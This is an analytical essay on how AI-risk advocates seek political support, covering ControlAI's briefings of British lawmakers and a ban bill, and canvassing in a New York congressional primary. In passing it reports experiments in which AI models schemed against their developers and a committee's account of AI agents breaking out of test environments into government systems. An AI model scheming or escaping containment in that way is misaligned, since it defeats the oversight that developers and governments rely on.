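Researchers could test part of the case for restraint by showing people the same warning from the same expert, with or without an unrelated partisan post, and measuring how much trust the expert loses among the other party's supporters. A large loss would support staying quiet about partisan politics, while a small one would suggest that audiences had already guessed the expert's politics or did not care.

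### Settling the rules before voters care

AI policy is easier to keep nonpartisan when the public isn't paying attention to it. In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht argues that advocates are wrong to assume that more public interest will bring better laws. Once voters care about AI, politicians will attach it to whatever they were already fighting about, such as unemployment, child safety or the power of large companies. AI policy will then depend more on the economy and the public mood than on the merits of a proposal.

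That matters most where a slightly wrong law could do harm. Leicht thinks this is true of rules for the most advanced models, because a clumsy rule might lead companies to use their best systems only in their own laboratories, where the public has less influence over them. As a warning, Leicht cites a bill by Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, two left-wing legislators who had taken up the case against unsafe AI. Leicht considers the bill so poorly designed that even its supporters defend it mainly as a way to "send a message".

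Leicht does not oppose all public campaigns, since some measures, such as large-scale redistribution after job losses, could never pass without them. Public anger is also good at stopping proposals, such as the ban on state AI laws. But Leicht argues in *The Flood* that the coalition that defeated the ban cannot easily make a deal, because most of its members would never give up state laws in return for narrow federal rules on AI safety. Leicht thinks this hurt the proposal by Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, which offered roughly that exchange.

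Leicht answers two obvious objections. The first is that quiet lawmaking keeps the public from having a say. Leicht admits to losing sleep over this, but replies that voters elect representatives to work on problems and can judge the results at the next election. The second is that companies will block any serious rule unless voters are watching. Leicht replies that companies should prefer a compromise now to the harsher laws an angry public may demand later.

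That second answer requires some advocates to campaign loudly while others negotiate quietly, because companies will fear public anger only if there is a real chance of it. In May 2026, private calls led Trump to postpone his order on testing AI models. This also counts against a purely quiet approach, since a president risks little by giving in to such calls when few voters are watching.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* objects more broadly to the years that people concerned about AI risk spent working behind the scenes, partly for fear of starting a race to build superintelligence. It argues that this left a vacuum that industry lobbyists, populist politicians and "radicalized individuals" are now filling.

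Leicht's case would be much stronger if Congress passed precise rules on catastrophic risk with little news coverage and over the companies' objections. The laws Congress passed quietly in 2017 and 2018 support it less, because few of them threatened a rich industry. If bills on catastrophic risk keep failing until a scandal or an accident forces a vote, advocates need public attention, even if it makes the rules less precise.

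### Building support in each party separately

Other advocates accept that parties matter and want a strong group inside each one. Companies and other successful lobbies often use Republicans to talk to Republicans and Democrats to talk to Democrats. Voters who take cues from their own party need to hear from people they recognize as members of it. A conservative who fears for the family and a liberal who fears corporate power can then support the same law for different reasons.

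Efforts to raise AI risk among conservatives grew quickly in 2026. In March, conservative groups and child-safety advocates started the Alliance for a Better Future, according to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026). Its policy council includes people from the Heritage Foundation and the Family Policy Alliance, and it expected to spend at least $10 million that year, Fox News reported. In May, more than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon and Steinhauser, asked the president to test and approve the most powerful models before release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Public First Action announced a $15 million project to support Republicans who favor guardrails, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*. Some donors set up separate super PACs for each party.

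Conservative groups that campaign on AI risk can be accused of being fronts. Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, published in a right-wing newsletter, attacks Humans First, a group that calls itself grassroots and conservative. The article says that effective altruists on the left built the group to regulate what AI systems can say, recruited a *War Room* correspondent as a co-founder, and "let the bipartisan optics do the work". Whether or not this account is true, it presents outside money as a reason for conservatives to distrust the group's message.

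Critics on the left object that alliances on AI help politicians whose other goals they oppose. Spitfire News, for example, criticized a Humans First organizer for praising Blackburn as someone trying to hold the AI industry accountable. The outlet says Blackburn had implied that the purpose of her online safety bill was to limit children's access to information about LGBTQ people.

The alliance might not last if AI companies addressed conservatives' complaints. Some of the complaints at the National Conservatism Conference were about the political opinions of chatbots, and a company could satisfy those critics with a conservative chatbot that was no safer than any other. Skeptics among AI safety advocates also said after Miller's talk that many Trump supporters would follow Trump if he praised AI. Miller's defenders answered that allies need to agree only on stopping superintelligence.

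Some conservatives have held their position against the White House. When they signed the May letter, the prevailing view among Trump's advisers was that light regulation would win the race with China. Amy Kremer, a longtime Tea Party figure who chairs Humans First, has kept up the pressure, and her group's spokesman told Republicans to "get their heads out of the sand" about data centers, according to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026). But these are activists rather than ordinary voters, and data centers are an everyday concern. A better test would be a bill that gave conservatives the child-safety rules they want but dropped the rules on catastrophe. If they still fought for the catastrophe rules, advocates would have won allies on AI risk itself.

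### Relying on one party

The last group of advocates would accept AI risk becoming a partisan issue. They reason that a party with a majority can pass laws. A proposal with mild support in both parties is easy to ignore, but one that a party adopts gains staff, donors, candidates and state governments. A Democratic legislature and governor enacted California's law on catastrophic risk, which took effect while Congress was still arguing.

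Democrats are the obvious allies for AI risk advocates. In Annenberg's poll, they were much likelier than Republicans to want more regulation of AI. By February 2026, a growing number of Democratic candidates were making AI rules central to their campaigns, according to Axios' *Democrats run on AI policy in 2026 campaigns* (2026). One reader of the essay about second causes argued that the movement should have joined the left years ago, because people with a left-wing suspicion of the profit motive would have been slower to take jobs at AI companies that then raced each other.

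The essay's author answered that much of the left does not share the movement's central belief that AI could escape human control. Many on the left think AI is a scam or barely works. Less than three months before the midterm elections, the Democratic Party had not set out a vision for AI, according to Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* (2026). Democratic control also does not guarantee strict rules, since a Democratic governor vetoed California's first attempt at an AI safety law.

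Even a united Democratic Party would face a Republican president, who can veto bills, until January 2029. If advocates made AI rules a Democratic cause, they would give Republicans, including some who now support testing, a new reason to oppose those rules. Whether to stay nonpartisan depends partly on how soon dangerous systems may arrive. Someone who expects them in twenty years might accept a long partisan fight, but two or three years is too short to wait for one party to win Congress and the presidency.

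State laws offer a way to compare partisan and nonpartisan strategies. A partisan strategy looks better if states under one party's control pass stronger rules on catastrophic risk than divided states do and those rules survive when power changes hands, but worse if the next majority repeals them.

*The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* suggests putting effort into choosing the next president. A president who took the danger seriously could slow development and force companies to adopt safety measures. Advocates could work in both parties' primaries without setting the parties against each other, and the few voters who put AI first would have more influence there than in a general election.

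## Briefing members of the British Parliament one by one

A ControlAI staff member urged experts to keep out of unrelated political disputes, and the group's own British campaign takes a similar approach. Since late 2024 its advisers have met lawmakers one at a time, given every party the same warning about extinction, and asked each lawmaker to endorse a public statement. They approach MPs in the elected House of Commons, peers in the unelected House of Lords, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

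### Getting a meeting

Leticia García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's campaign, gives the fullest account of the method in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025). ControlAI began with no contacts in Parliament. García Martínez first looked for lawmakers with a known interest in AI. That was slow, so she started writing to lawmakers she didn't know, and more of them agreed to meet than she expected. She wrote again to those who did not answer, and ended meetings by asking which colleagues might be interested.

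Lawmakers had a practical reason to accept a briefing. An MP typically has three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems, and some peers have no staff. A 45-minute briefing gave lawmakers information they had no time to research themselves.

García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85 percent of the members she briefed were only somewhat familiar with AI, mainly from using chatbots for simple tasks such as help with a speech. One aide told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" Lawmakers who ignored her messages may have known even less about AI or been less interested in it.

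### What the advisers told them

The briefings relied heavily on the 2023 extinction statement. García Martínez thinks an advocate who announces that AI could kill everyone will have to prove it, and lacks the standing to do so. She instead handed over the list of signatories, pointed out Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of the leading AI companies, and then explained why such people were worried.

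Developers train AI systems on large amounts of data rather than writing their behavior line by line, and even developers understand little of how the resulting systems work. Companies are also building systems that act with less human instruction. As evidence that this could go wrong, the advisers described experiments in which AI models schemed against their developers.

They also argued that AI developers, like companies in other dangerous industries, should have to prove their systems safe. Engineers must show that a bridge can bear several times its expected load, and drug companies must test a medicine before selling it. To show that the public agreed, they brought press articles and a poll ControlAI had run with YouGov, in which 79 percent of Britons supported an AI regulator and 87 percent wanted developers to prove safety before release. These figures do not show how important the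 issue was to the people polled.

The table lists objections that García Martínez met and the replies she recommends.

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| Technology executives exaggerate the danger to attract investment | Independent scientists agree, and some employees risked millions of dollars in shares to speak out |
| Today's chatbots are unimpressive | Give real examples of worrying behavior |
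| Governments cannot even get suicide videos off the internet | That is why they should act before the technology is released |
| A company's board would stop a dangerous project | Do boards always prevent harm? |
| Only a conscious or evil machine would scheme | It need only work out that its developer's plan does not serve its own goals |

The replies are more useful for continuing a conversation than for settling the disagreement. Boards sometimes fail, but that does not show they would fail here. The answer about suicide videos gives no reason to think governments would do better with AI.

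### What a signature means

The statement says that Nobel Prize winners, scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It praises specialized AI but warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It asks Britain to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems.

Staffers and MPs who saw the text early predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", according to García Martínez's later account, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. ControlAI kept the word, and more than 100 lawmakers had signed by February 2026.

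But signing the statement commits a signatory to less than that word suggests. The statement says that experts have warned of extinction, which is true whether or not the experts are right, and it does not call for a ban. Labour had also made the promise itself, pledging "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" in its 2024 election manifesto, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). A Labour MP could therefore sign without contradicting party policy. Because Labour won the election, a Conservative could sign to remind the government that it had not delivered.

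Signatories can also want different things. Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the Lords, leads the campaign among lawmakers. She told Ahmed (*Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, 2026) that success would include both recognition of superintelligence as a threat and "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI.

### How many signed

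| Date | Meetings | Supporters | Share who signed after a briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | More than 70 lawmakers briefed | About 25, if a third of them signed | 1 in 3 |
| February 2026 | More than 150, of which 140 were first briefings | More than 100 | |
| May 5, 2026 | More than 160 | 125 | 48.5% |
| July 30, 2026 | | More than 125 | |

The first two rows come from García Martínez and the last from Ahmed. The May 2026 figures come from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an online assessment by lgonza and a co-author. Both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found, and they disclose this conflict of interest.

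Of the 125 supporters, 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures. The other 93 were split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so about 46 were MPs, or 7 percent of the 650. lgonza does not break the total down by party. The names on ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* include the Conservative former minister John Whittingdale and Labour's Anneliese Dodds, so the support crosses party lines, but it could still come mostly from one party.

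García Martínez says the first ten supporters were the hardest to win. Support then grew steadily with each briefing until it reached 40 or 50, when supporters began introducing colleagues and growth sped up. The totals fit this account. If 48.5 percent of some 160 meetings produced a signature, briefings account for at most about 78 of the 125 supporters. More than a third must have signed without a briefing, and lgonza credits constituents' emails with only five to ten. Many of the rest may have signed because people they trusted already had. They took less political risk than the first ten, and may know less about what they endorsed.

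lgonza calls the campaign one of the fastest in recent British politics after comparing it with eight others. The closest match is Zero Hour, which won the backing of 246 members of the two Westminster houses for a climate and nature bill in about five and a half years, or 45 a year. On lgonza's figures ControlAI gained about 94 a year. However, that includes the other legislatures and starts the clock in December 2024, while García Martínez dates the first briefings to September. Counting only Westminster, and from September, ControlAI gained about 56 a year. That is still quicker than Zero Hour, but the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on leaving the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in a year.

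Outside reporters have confirmed that prominent people support the campaign. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* named the former defense secretary Des Browne among the campaign's leaders and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn among ControlAI's backers. Supporters sign publicly, so anyone can check their names, but nobody outside the campaign appears to have verified how many lawmakers heard the pitch and declined.

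### Advice for talking to friends

ControlAI's *Talking to friends and the public* advises members of the public to start with something the listener already cares about, such as climate change or aircraft safety. They should then describe what AI can do today, followed by near-term problems and finally the long-term danger. García Martínez's briefings instead presented experts' warnings of extinction first, to earn attention for the explanation.

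Both approaches avoid jargon, compare AI with industries that already have safety rules, and end by suggesting something the listener can do. García Martínez began bringing up next steps earlier after a lawmaker interrupted her to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?"

Both also quote the heads of AI companies, which may work better in Parliament than elsewhere. In Engagious's focus groups, executives' warnings did not move American conservatives. The script that did persuade people began with present harms, much as ControlAI's public guide suggests. ControlAI has not published results for the guide that can be compared with those of the briefings.

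### From signatures to a bill

The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026. Lord Fairfax secured the first, on January 8, in which a peer asked the government to recognize the threat of extinction, prevent superintelligence from being built in Britain and seek an international ban, according to Westminster Brief's *AI systems risks*. In the second, Lord Hunt, a Labour peer who said he was "no Luddite", urged safeguards and an international agreement (Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). In another speech, a peer recalled that a British committee had proposed a 14-day limit on research with human embryos before scientists could keep embryos alive that long (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

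In March, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill, with support from 11 MPs in the Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru parties. The amendment, which ControlAI helped draft, would let ministers shut down data centers or AI systems in an emergency. The Commons had not considered it by early May, and in July Sobel was asking the Lords to take it up.

On September 8, Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. ControlAI had written it with a parliamentary lawyer, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The bill would make it a crime to develop AI capable of seriously damaging national security by overriding or evading human authorities, and would require the government to seek a worldwide ban. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills from individual members very rarely become law, because they lack government support and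 time for debate.

Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers sent a letter asking Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back the ban. They included 15 former ministers, as well as members of the Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National parties, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The letter is better evidence of support for a ban than the 125 signatures, because its signatories asked for one.

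Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government had refused to back a ban, though it was "exploring" narrower measures on national security. At Labour's conference soon afterwards, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, since copyright law made it illegal to train the most advanced models there. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". A lawyer quoted by Breese (2026) in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* said Narayan was overstating the law. Copyright owners can sue a developer who copies their work, but that is not a ban on training.

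Burnham promised to put AI "centre stage" when Britain leads the G20 group of major economies in 2027, and to develop a global code. The 70 lawmakers had asked him to use Britain's G20 leadership to seek an international agreement, whereas the code he promised need not prohibit anything. Labour had still not kept its manifesto promise in October, when Rough found that the government had introduced no law on the most powerful models.

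Pressure also came from Parliament's committees. On November 18, a Commons committee of Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat MPs listed ten gaps in British AI policy, including the lack of a "power to stop" dangerous systems. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) cites recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments and entered government systems. Those incidents could have prompted much of the autumn's activity without ControlAI. The January debates are easier to credit to the campaign because they came before the incidents. However, García Martínez thinks sexualized deepfakes and the speed of AI progress were already making lawmakers more receptive.

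### Why the method may not transfer to Washington

García Martínez expected Labour and Conservative meetings to feel different, but found that party mattered less than a lawmaker's background, such as training in computer science or a child who worked in technology. She gave every party the same message, so we can't tell from her experience whether a bipartisan framing would have worked better or worse than a partisan one. British politics also differs from American politics in ways that make it easier to collect signatures but harder to turn them into law.

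British governments usually have a majority in the Commons and control most of its time, and parties instruct their MPs how to vote. In October 2011, 81 Conservative MPs defied their leaders to vote for a referendum on the European Union, but the motion failed. By contrast, Marsha Blackburn's change of mind helped defeat a proposed American ban on state AI laws within a day. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign, another of lgonza's comparisons, got 412 MPs to sign in support of a climate law, but Parliament passed it only after the government adopted the idea.

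A British campaign therefore most needs to persuade ministers, but AI companies meet them far more often than ControlAI does. lgonza counted at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the industry or its supporters from late 2024 through 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. Some of those meetings will have been routine, but ControlAI has not had the same success with ministers as with ordinary members.

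Signing is also safer in Britain than in the United States. García Martínez notes that American technology companies and investors were preparing to spend up to $200 million on the 2026 elections through two super PACs. British law limits campaign spending, and about half of ControlAI's Westminster supporters are peers, who don't stand for election. Narayan says Britain lacks the energy and data centers to build superintelligence, so it would lose less from a ban than the United States would.

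Members of Congress may be harder to meet as well. According to lgonza, in about nine months the equivalent of 1.2 ControlAI staff briefed 18 members of Congress and aides in more than 90 offices, while one employee in Canada met 100 lawmakers. American advocates using this method would often be persuading aides, who cannot sign anything on a member's behalf without permission.

Labour MPs have not yet had to choose between this cause and their party. They could sign the original statement as a reminder of their own manifesto, and those who signed the September letter were making a request of their leader. They would have to choose if Burnham ordered them to vote against a ban.

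## Conversations with voters in a New York primary

In the spring of 2026, a group of American volunteers talked to strangers on Manhattan sidewalks about AI risk while canvassing for Alex Bores, a Democratic state legislator running for Congress in New York's 12th district. They had a flyer and perhaps a few minutes with each person, whereas ControlAI's advisers could choose which lawmakers to write to and had 45 minutes to explain themselves.

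Bores had championed the RAISE Act, a state law that makes developers of powerful AI models publish information on their safeguards. The 12th district covers the middle of Manhattan and has the highest income per person in the country, according to the public radio station WYSU (2026). It votes so heavily for Democrats that the party's primary on June 23 would almost certainly decide its representative. The race was therefore a good place to look for an issue public. NOTUS's *This Democratic Primary Will Test if Voters Care About AI* treated the race as a measure of how much AI mattered to voters.

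### The attacks on Bores and the result

Bores's supporters had expected him to say little about AI because few voters ranked it highly, according to *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, an online fundraising essay from April 2026. After Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by technology investors and executives who want lighter AI rules, made him its main target in November 2025, he began talking about AI constantly.

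An early advertisement against Bores warned that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", WYSU reported. By February the super PAC had spent $1 million on an advertisement about his past job at the data company Palantir, according to Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026). Many Democrats dislike Palantir for its work with immigration authorities. The change of subject suggests that the super PAC's strategists did not expect Manhattan Democrats to object to AI regulation.

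The April essay put the spending on attack advertisements at about $2.5 million. By June, Bores's volunteers were telling voters it was $10 million.

The attacks brought Bores national coverage that House candidates rarely get, most of it about why AI billionaires wanted to stop him. They also drew attention to his own backers. Fortune (2026) reported that at a debate in June, his rival Micah Lasher said Anthropic was spending $1 million and a cryptocurrency billionaire $3.5 million to elect Bores. Another rival, Jack Schlossberg, called Bores's proposed AI rules "a dream come true" for technology companies because they would give the companies too much control. Critics of the 2023 extinction statement had made much the same accusation.

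Bores lost to Lasher. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) quotes Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode AI, which favors AI safety rules. Calvin said that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash had carried him "to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". But one of Bores's supporters noted during the campaign that no candidate had reached double digits until fairly late. Bores would probably have risen somewhat anyway as voters began to pay attention.

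The advertisements also did some harm. Volunteers met many people who had absorbed the charges about Palantir. One woman showed a canvasser a full-page attack on Bores and insisted it was a newspaper article, even after he pointed to the line naming Leading the Future as the sponsor.

The result is weak evidence of how much voters cared about AI, because someone who wanted strict AI rules could vote for either man. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers. He also had the support of most of the local party, including the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg had promised to spend $5 million for him.

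Still, the loss may discourage other politicians. The April essay argued that Leading the Future mainly wanted to make an example of Bores so that other legislators would hesitate to support AI safety rules. Lasher supported the same law without becoming a target, so a cautious legislator could conclude that it is safe to vote for such a law as long as they don't become known for it.

### A conversation on the sidewalk

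One of Bores's volunteers published a detailed account of these conversations that spring. The volunteer lived in the district, had spent about 160 hours canvassing for various campaigns since 2020, and had worked about five shifts for Bores in the previous month. The volunteer's main claim was that within about six months, voters had become "surprisingly open" to talking about AI risk.

A conversation began when someone slowed to look at a flyer and a volunteer got them talking. Volunteers usually checked early that the person was a registered Democrat who lived in the district, since nobody else could vote in the primary. They then expressed alarm about AI and asked whether the voter felt the same.

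If so, the volunteer gave reasons in everyday language: people could lose control of AI, the companies building it did not know how it worked, and those companies were moving too fast because they were racing each other. The volunteer did not estimate the chance of extinction or describe how it might happen.

The volunteer then presented Bores as someone who wanted companies to answer for "mass damages", and preferred this to proposals that had little to do with catastrophe, such as a ban on medical advice from chatbots. The volunteer ended by asking the voter to take some campaign literature or leave a name and zip code.

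The volunteer reported that about 90 percent of voters stayed for the whole conversation and that four to eight conversations an hour were persuasive, meaning that the voter agreed to the request and seemed at least 15 percent more likely to vote for Bores. The volunteer had never seen an issue work so well. Canvassers normally have to find out what a voter already cares about and connect it to the candidate, but these voters were willing to discuss a subject the canvasser had chosen.

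These figures describe a small and unusual group. Shifts for Bores ran from two to four hours, so five shifts total 10 to 20 hours and somewhere between 40 and 160 persuasive conversations. The 90 percent figure probably excludes everyone who walked past without stopping. The volunteer also limited the claim to college-educated voters, who are common in the country's richest district. The volunteer was good at this work, although other canvassers who cared about AI safety reported similar numbers.

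The volunteer observed attention and a very small action, and neither tells us how high AI ranked among these voters' priorities.

### What voters meant by losing control

Readers of the account questioned whether these conversations were about AI risk at all. One argued that most hostility to AI concerns its use by large companies, employers and governments. Ordinary people have no control over these, so a voter who agrees that "we could lose control" may be thinking of a boss who replaces staff with software. This reader thought the idea of AI itself taking over is so strange that most people would never think of it outside a conversation about a film.

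The reader compared the volunteer to a UFO enthusiast who hears that astronomers worry about "the UFO problem" and decides that astronomers believe in alien spaceships. The astronomers are actually worried that people keep believing in UFOs.

The volunteer conceded part of this. Nobody had been asked to agree that extinction was a greater worry than unemployment, and the volunteer knew of no one else in the group who spoke explicitly about AI risk. But the volunteer had expected to hear that AI was a bubble or only predicted the next word, and so thought that a voter who agreed that the companies did not understand their own product had already accepted the hardest part of the argument. The volunteer also thought that going further might do harm, because people lose the will to act when a conversation turns to everyone dying soon.

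The volunteer also answered the comparison, arguing that political allies do not need to share a theory. UFO enthusiasts and astronomers can campaign together for better telescopes without agreeing about aliens. On this view, a voter who fears losing a job and a voter who fears extinction can both support safety testing.

The reply works as long as the two groups want the same thing. The volunteer admitted that the groups would split if a serious movement to stop AI development appeared, because stopping it now would cause a recession. The movement would then be asking people who had joined to protect their jobs to risk them. Safety testing poses a milder version of the problem because, as the volunteer acknowledged, it does little for someone whose main fear is unemployment.

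Another reader reported that strangers tended to ask whether AI would take their jobs and whether it would take over the world, and that they took the first question more seriously. That suggests the idea of a takeover occurs to people without prompting, but it doesn't show which idea a voter had in mind when agreeing with a canvasser. A canvasser could find out by asking "Control by whom?" and writing down the answers.

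Accounts by other volunteers give more reason to doubt that AI risk was what won people over. Tom Smith, who also canvassed for Bores, published a friend's write-up of four conversations, with the friend's guess at each voter's chance of supporting Bores before and after each conversation.

| Voter | What the canvasser talked about | Chance of voting for Bores, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Middle-aged woman, put off by Palantir and Anthropic's support for Bores | Ten minutes on the facts behind both charges | 10% to 60% |
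| Young man who had volunteered for Mayor Zohran Mamdani | Bores's progressive record and the billionaires attacking him | 30% to 85% |
| About six people on different occasions | A major Trump donor was funding the attacks | 45% to 70% |
| French man with a technical degree, opposed to the RAISE Act | How modest the law's requirements were | 5% to 30% |

The canvasser did not describe a catastrophe in any of the four. The argument about the Trump donor was the most efficient, since it took about thirty seconds and one typical answer was "that's all I needed to hear". It was also a party cue, because these voters did not need an opinion on AI to conclude that a Democrat whom Trump's donors were attacking deserved their vote. The argument had no downside in a Democratic primary, but it would probably have put off Republicans, whose votes an AI bill may need in Congress.

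Smith found that most voters asked the same few basic questions, or just wanted to see that an enthusiastic young person supported the candidate. If so, the canvassers' presence may have mattered more than what they said about AI.

### A survey of 101 people

Another amateur project asked explicitly about superhuman AI. Its organizer and two friends interviewed 101 people in New York and New Jersey. They met about half of them by ringing doorbells and the rest in parks or on the street. About ten interviews were in Spanish.

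The organizer told people that some companies were trying to build AI "far smarter than any human at nearly everything" and asked whether anyone should develop it. Of the 96 people who gave an opinion, only two wanted development to go ahead under current regulations or as fast as possible. Almost everyone worried that such AI would become too powerful to control, and the vast majority favored slower development and international treaties to limit AI.

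This answers part of the objection about employers, because the question described the AI itself, not the people using it. But the numbers are too one-sided to take literally. In the Future of Life Institute's national poll, 16 percent gave a similar answer. At that rate, about 15 of the 96 would have done so.

The way the organizer asked the question could explain some of the difference. People first had to say whether superhuman AI should exist, and only those who said yes heard the detailed options. When reading out a full list of answers confused people, the organizer listened to what they said and then offered the two or three closest choices. This made the interviews easier but left much to the organizer's judgment. The organizer also had to judge when to ask "are you sure?" and how to record someone who rambled and refused to choose.

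The organizer acknowledged other biases, starting with the fact that people who open the door to a stranger with a survey are not typical. Visits before 4 p.m. reached mostly people above working age, and later visits were skewed toward houses with their lights on. The team skipped apartment buildings because it was unsure of the law, which left out much of New York City. One reader pointed out that the city's less crowded neighborhoods are usually richer, and the organizer replied that the team had looked for neighborhoods that were both poorer and less crowded. The organizer thought the sample resembled the country in ethnicity, income, education and politics, but everyone in it came from two neighboring states.

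Some respondents had never heard of AI. The organizer explained it to them as a computer that does the thinking of humans, like ChatGPT or a self-driving car, then asked for their views on superhuman AI a minute or two later. One woman who had heard of it said there was no need to worry, because AI had already existed for thousands of years in the twelfth dimension.

The question most relevant to elections worked worst. It asked whether people would be more or less likely to support a politician who favored "limits on developing more powerful AI". Many people seemed to remember only the last few words. Some said they hated AI and never used it, then answered that they would be "much less likely" to support the politician. An earlier version used the word "controls" for AI policy, and at least one person thought it meant politicians taking control of the machines. Others said they would be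 less likely to support any politician, whatever the policy. The organizer decided a future survey should ask about a law instead of a politician.

The survey therefore adds to the evidence that people dislike the idea of superhuman AI once someone describes it to them, but it doesn't show whether they would base their vote on the issue. The problem with "limits" may also have affected the canvassing, because nobody checked what voters thought they had agreed to.

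### How many votes the conversations could win

The first volunteer's figures imply a large effect. If each persuasive conversation makes a voter 15 percentage points more likely to support Bores, four to eight of them an hour would yield 0.6 to 1.2 votes. But if the volunteer meant "15 percent more likely" as a proportional increase, a voter who started at 40 percent would rise only to 46 percent, and the yield would fall to between 0.24 and 0.48 votes an hour.

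Smith's estimate for most canvassers is much lower, at 0.1 to 0.3 votes an hour. An average canvasser had about three meaningful conversations an hour. In a good one, an undecided voter might go from a 50 percent chance of supporting Bores to 70 percent. Smith's group halved that gain, to 0.1 votes, because the voter might not turn out or might be exaggerating to be polite. Three such conversations would yield 0.3 votes an hour, which Smith thought was still somewhat too high. When he asked canvassers how many people they had persuaded in an hour, they said about one.

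The April essay gave a rate of one vote for every five to ten hours, which its author called a "pretty uninformed" guess. At that rate, 50 volunteers who each gave 40 hours would gain a campaign 200 to 400 votes.

| Basis of the estimate | Votes an hour | Votes from 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| First volunteer's figures, at 15 points a conversation | 0.6 to 1.2 | 1,200 to 2,400 |
| Canvassers' own guesses, reported by Smith | About 1 | About 2,000 |
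| Smith's estimate after discounts | 0.1 to 0.3 | 200 to 600 |
| *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* | 0.1 to 0.2 | 200 to 400 |

The first volunteer's figures are close to other canvassers' estimates before Smith discounted them. Canvassers see a voter nod and take a flyer, but they don't see whether the voter later stays home or hears from a rival campaign. This makes the lower estimates more believable, though they too rest on impressions rather than vote counts.

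Bores lost by a few thousand votes. If the gap was 3,000, closing it at Smith's rates would have taken another 10,000 to 30,000 hours of canvassing. Half as many hours would have been enough if every new vote came from a Lasher supporter, because each switch would also have taken a vote from Lasher. Smith had imagined 100 people handing out flyers for eight hours a day over two weeks, which he called unprecedented for a congressional race. That would total 11,200 hours and, at those rates, win roughly 1,100 to 3,400 votes.

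Such an effort would also need each extra canvasser to be nearly as useful as the last. Smith thought this would be true for up to about 50 people canvassing at once, since the district has around a thousand blocks and volunteers at less promising spots did almost as well as the others. Someone who had campaigned for the Australian Greens disagreed, saying that in inner-city areas there, additional canvassing seemed to stop helping at well under 100 volunteers. But voting is compulsory in Australia, so canvassers there gain nothing by getting supporters to the polls.

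The volunteers had faster ways to win votes than talking to strangers. The April essay gives a rough guess of one vote an hour for talking to people one already knows, five to ten times its figure for strangers. One canvasser sent about 20 messages inviting friends to come along and got seven new volunteers, some of whom put in more hours than the canvasser did.

The canvassing may still have been worthwhile despite the defeat, since nobody knew the margin beforehand. Smith calculated that about 2 percent of primaries for open seats are decided by 100 votes or fewer, and he estimated that 250 extra votes would raise Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point. Whether that was worth 750 hours of skilled work depends on how much better Bores would have been than Lasher on AI. Supporters expected Bores to become the House Democrats' leading voice on the issue, but Lasher had backed the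 same law, so the gap between them was smaller than it would have been if Bores had faced an opponent of AI rules.

### What experiments have found about canvassing

Campaigns can measure the effect of canvassing by randomly choosing which voters to contact and later comparing them with the rest. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman collected 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising and added nine of their own. On average, contact had no effect on which candidate people chose in a general election.

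They found two rare exceptions. Contact could work when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the campaign worked hard to find persuadable voters. It could also appear to work when a campaign reached voters long before the election and measured their opinions immediately, but the effect faded before they voted. The first volunteer judged each voter at the end of the conversation, when an effect would look largest.

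Canvassers have a better chance of persuading voters in a primary than in a general election, because party loyalty does not decide the result. Kalla and Broockman found persuasive effects in primaries and in votes on ballot measures, so Smith's figure of ten points for a good conversation is possible. But this primary had unusually heavy advertising, and Smith expected canvassing to work better in races where voters had heard less about the candidates.

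The evidence that canvassing raises turnout is stronger. Alan Gerber and Donald Green ran an experiment with about 30,000 registered voters in New Haven, Connecticut, before the 1998 election, and described it in *The Effects of Canvassing, Telephone Calls, and Direct Mail on Voter Turnout* (2000). In-person visits raised turnout substantially, mail raised it slightly, and telephone calls did not raise it.

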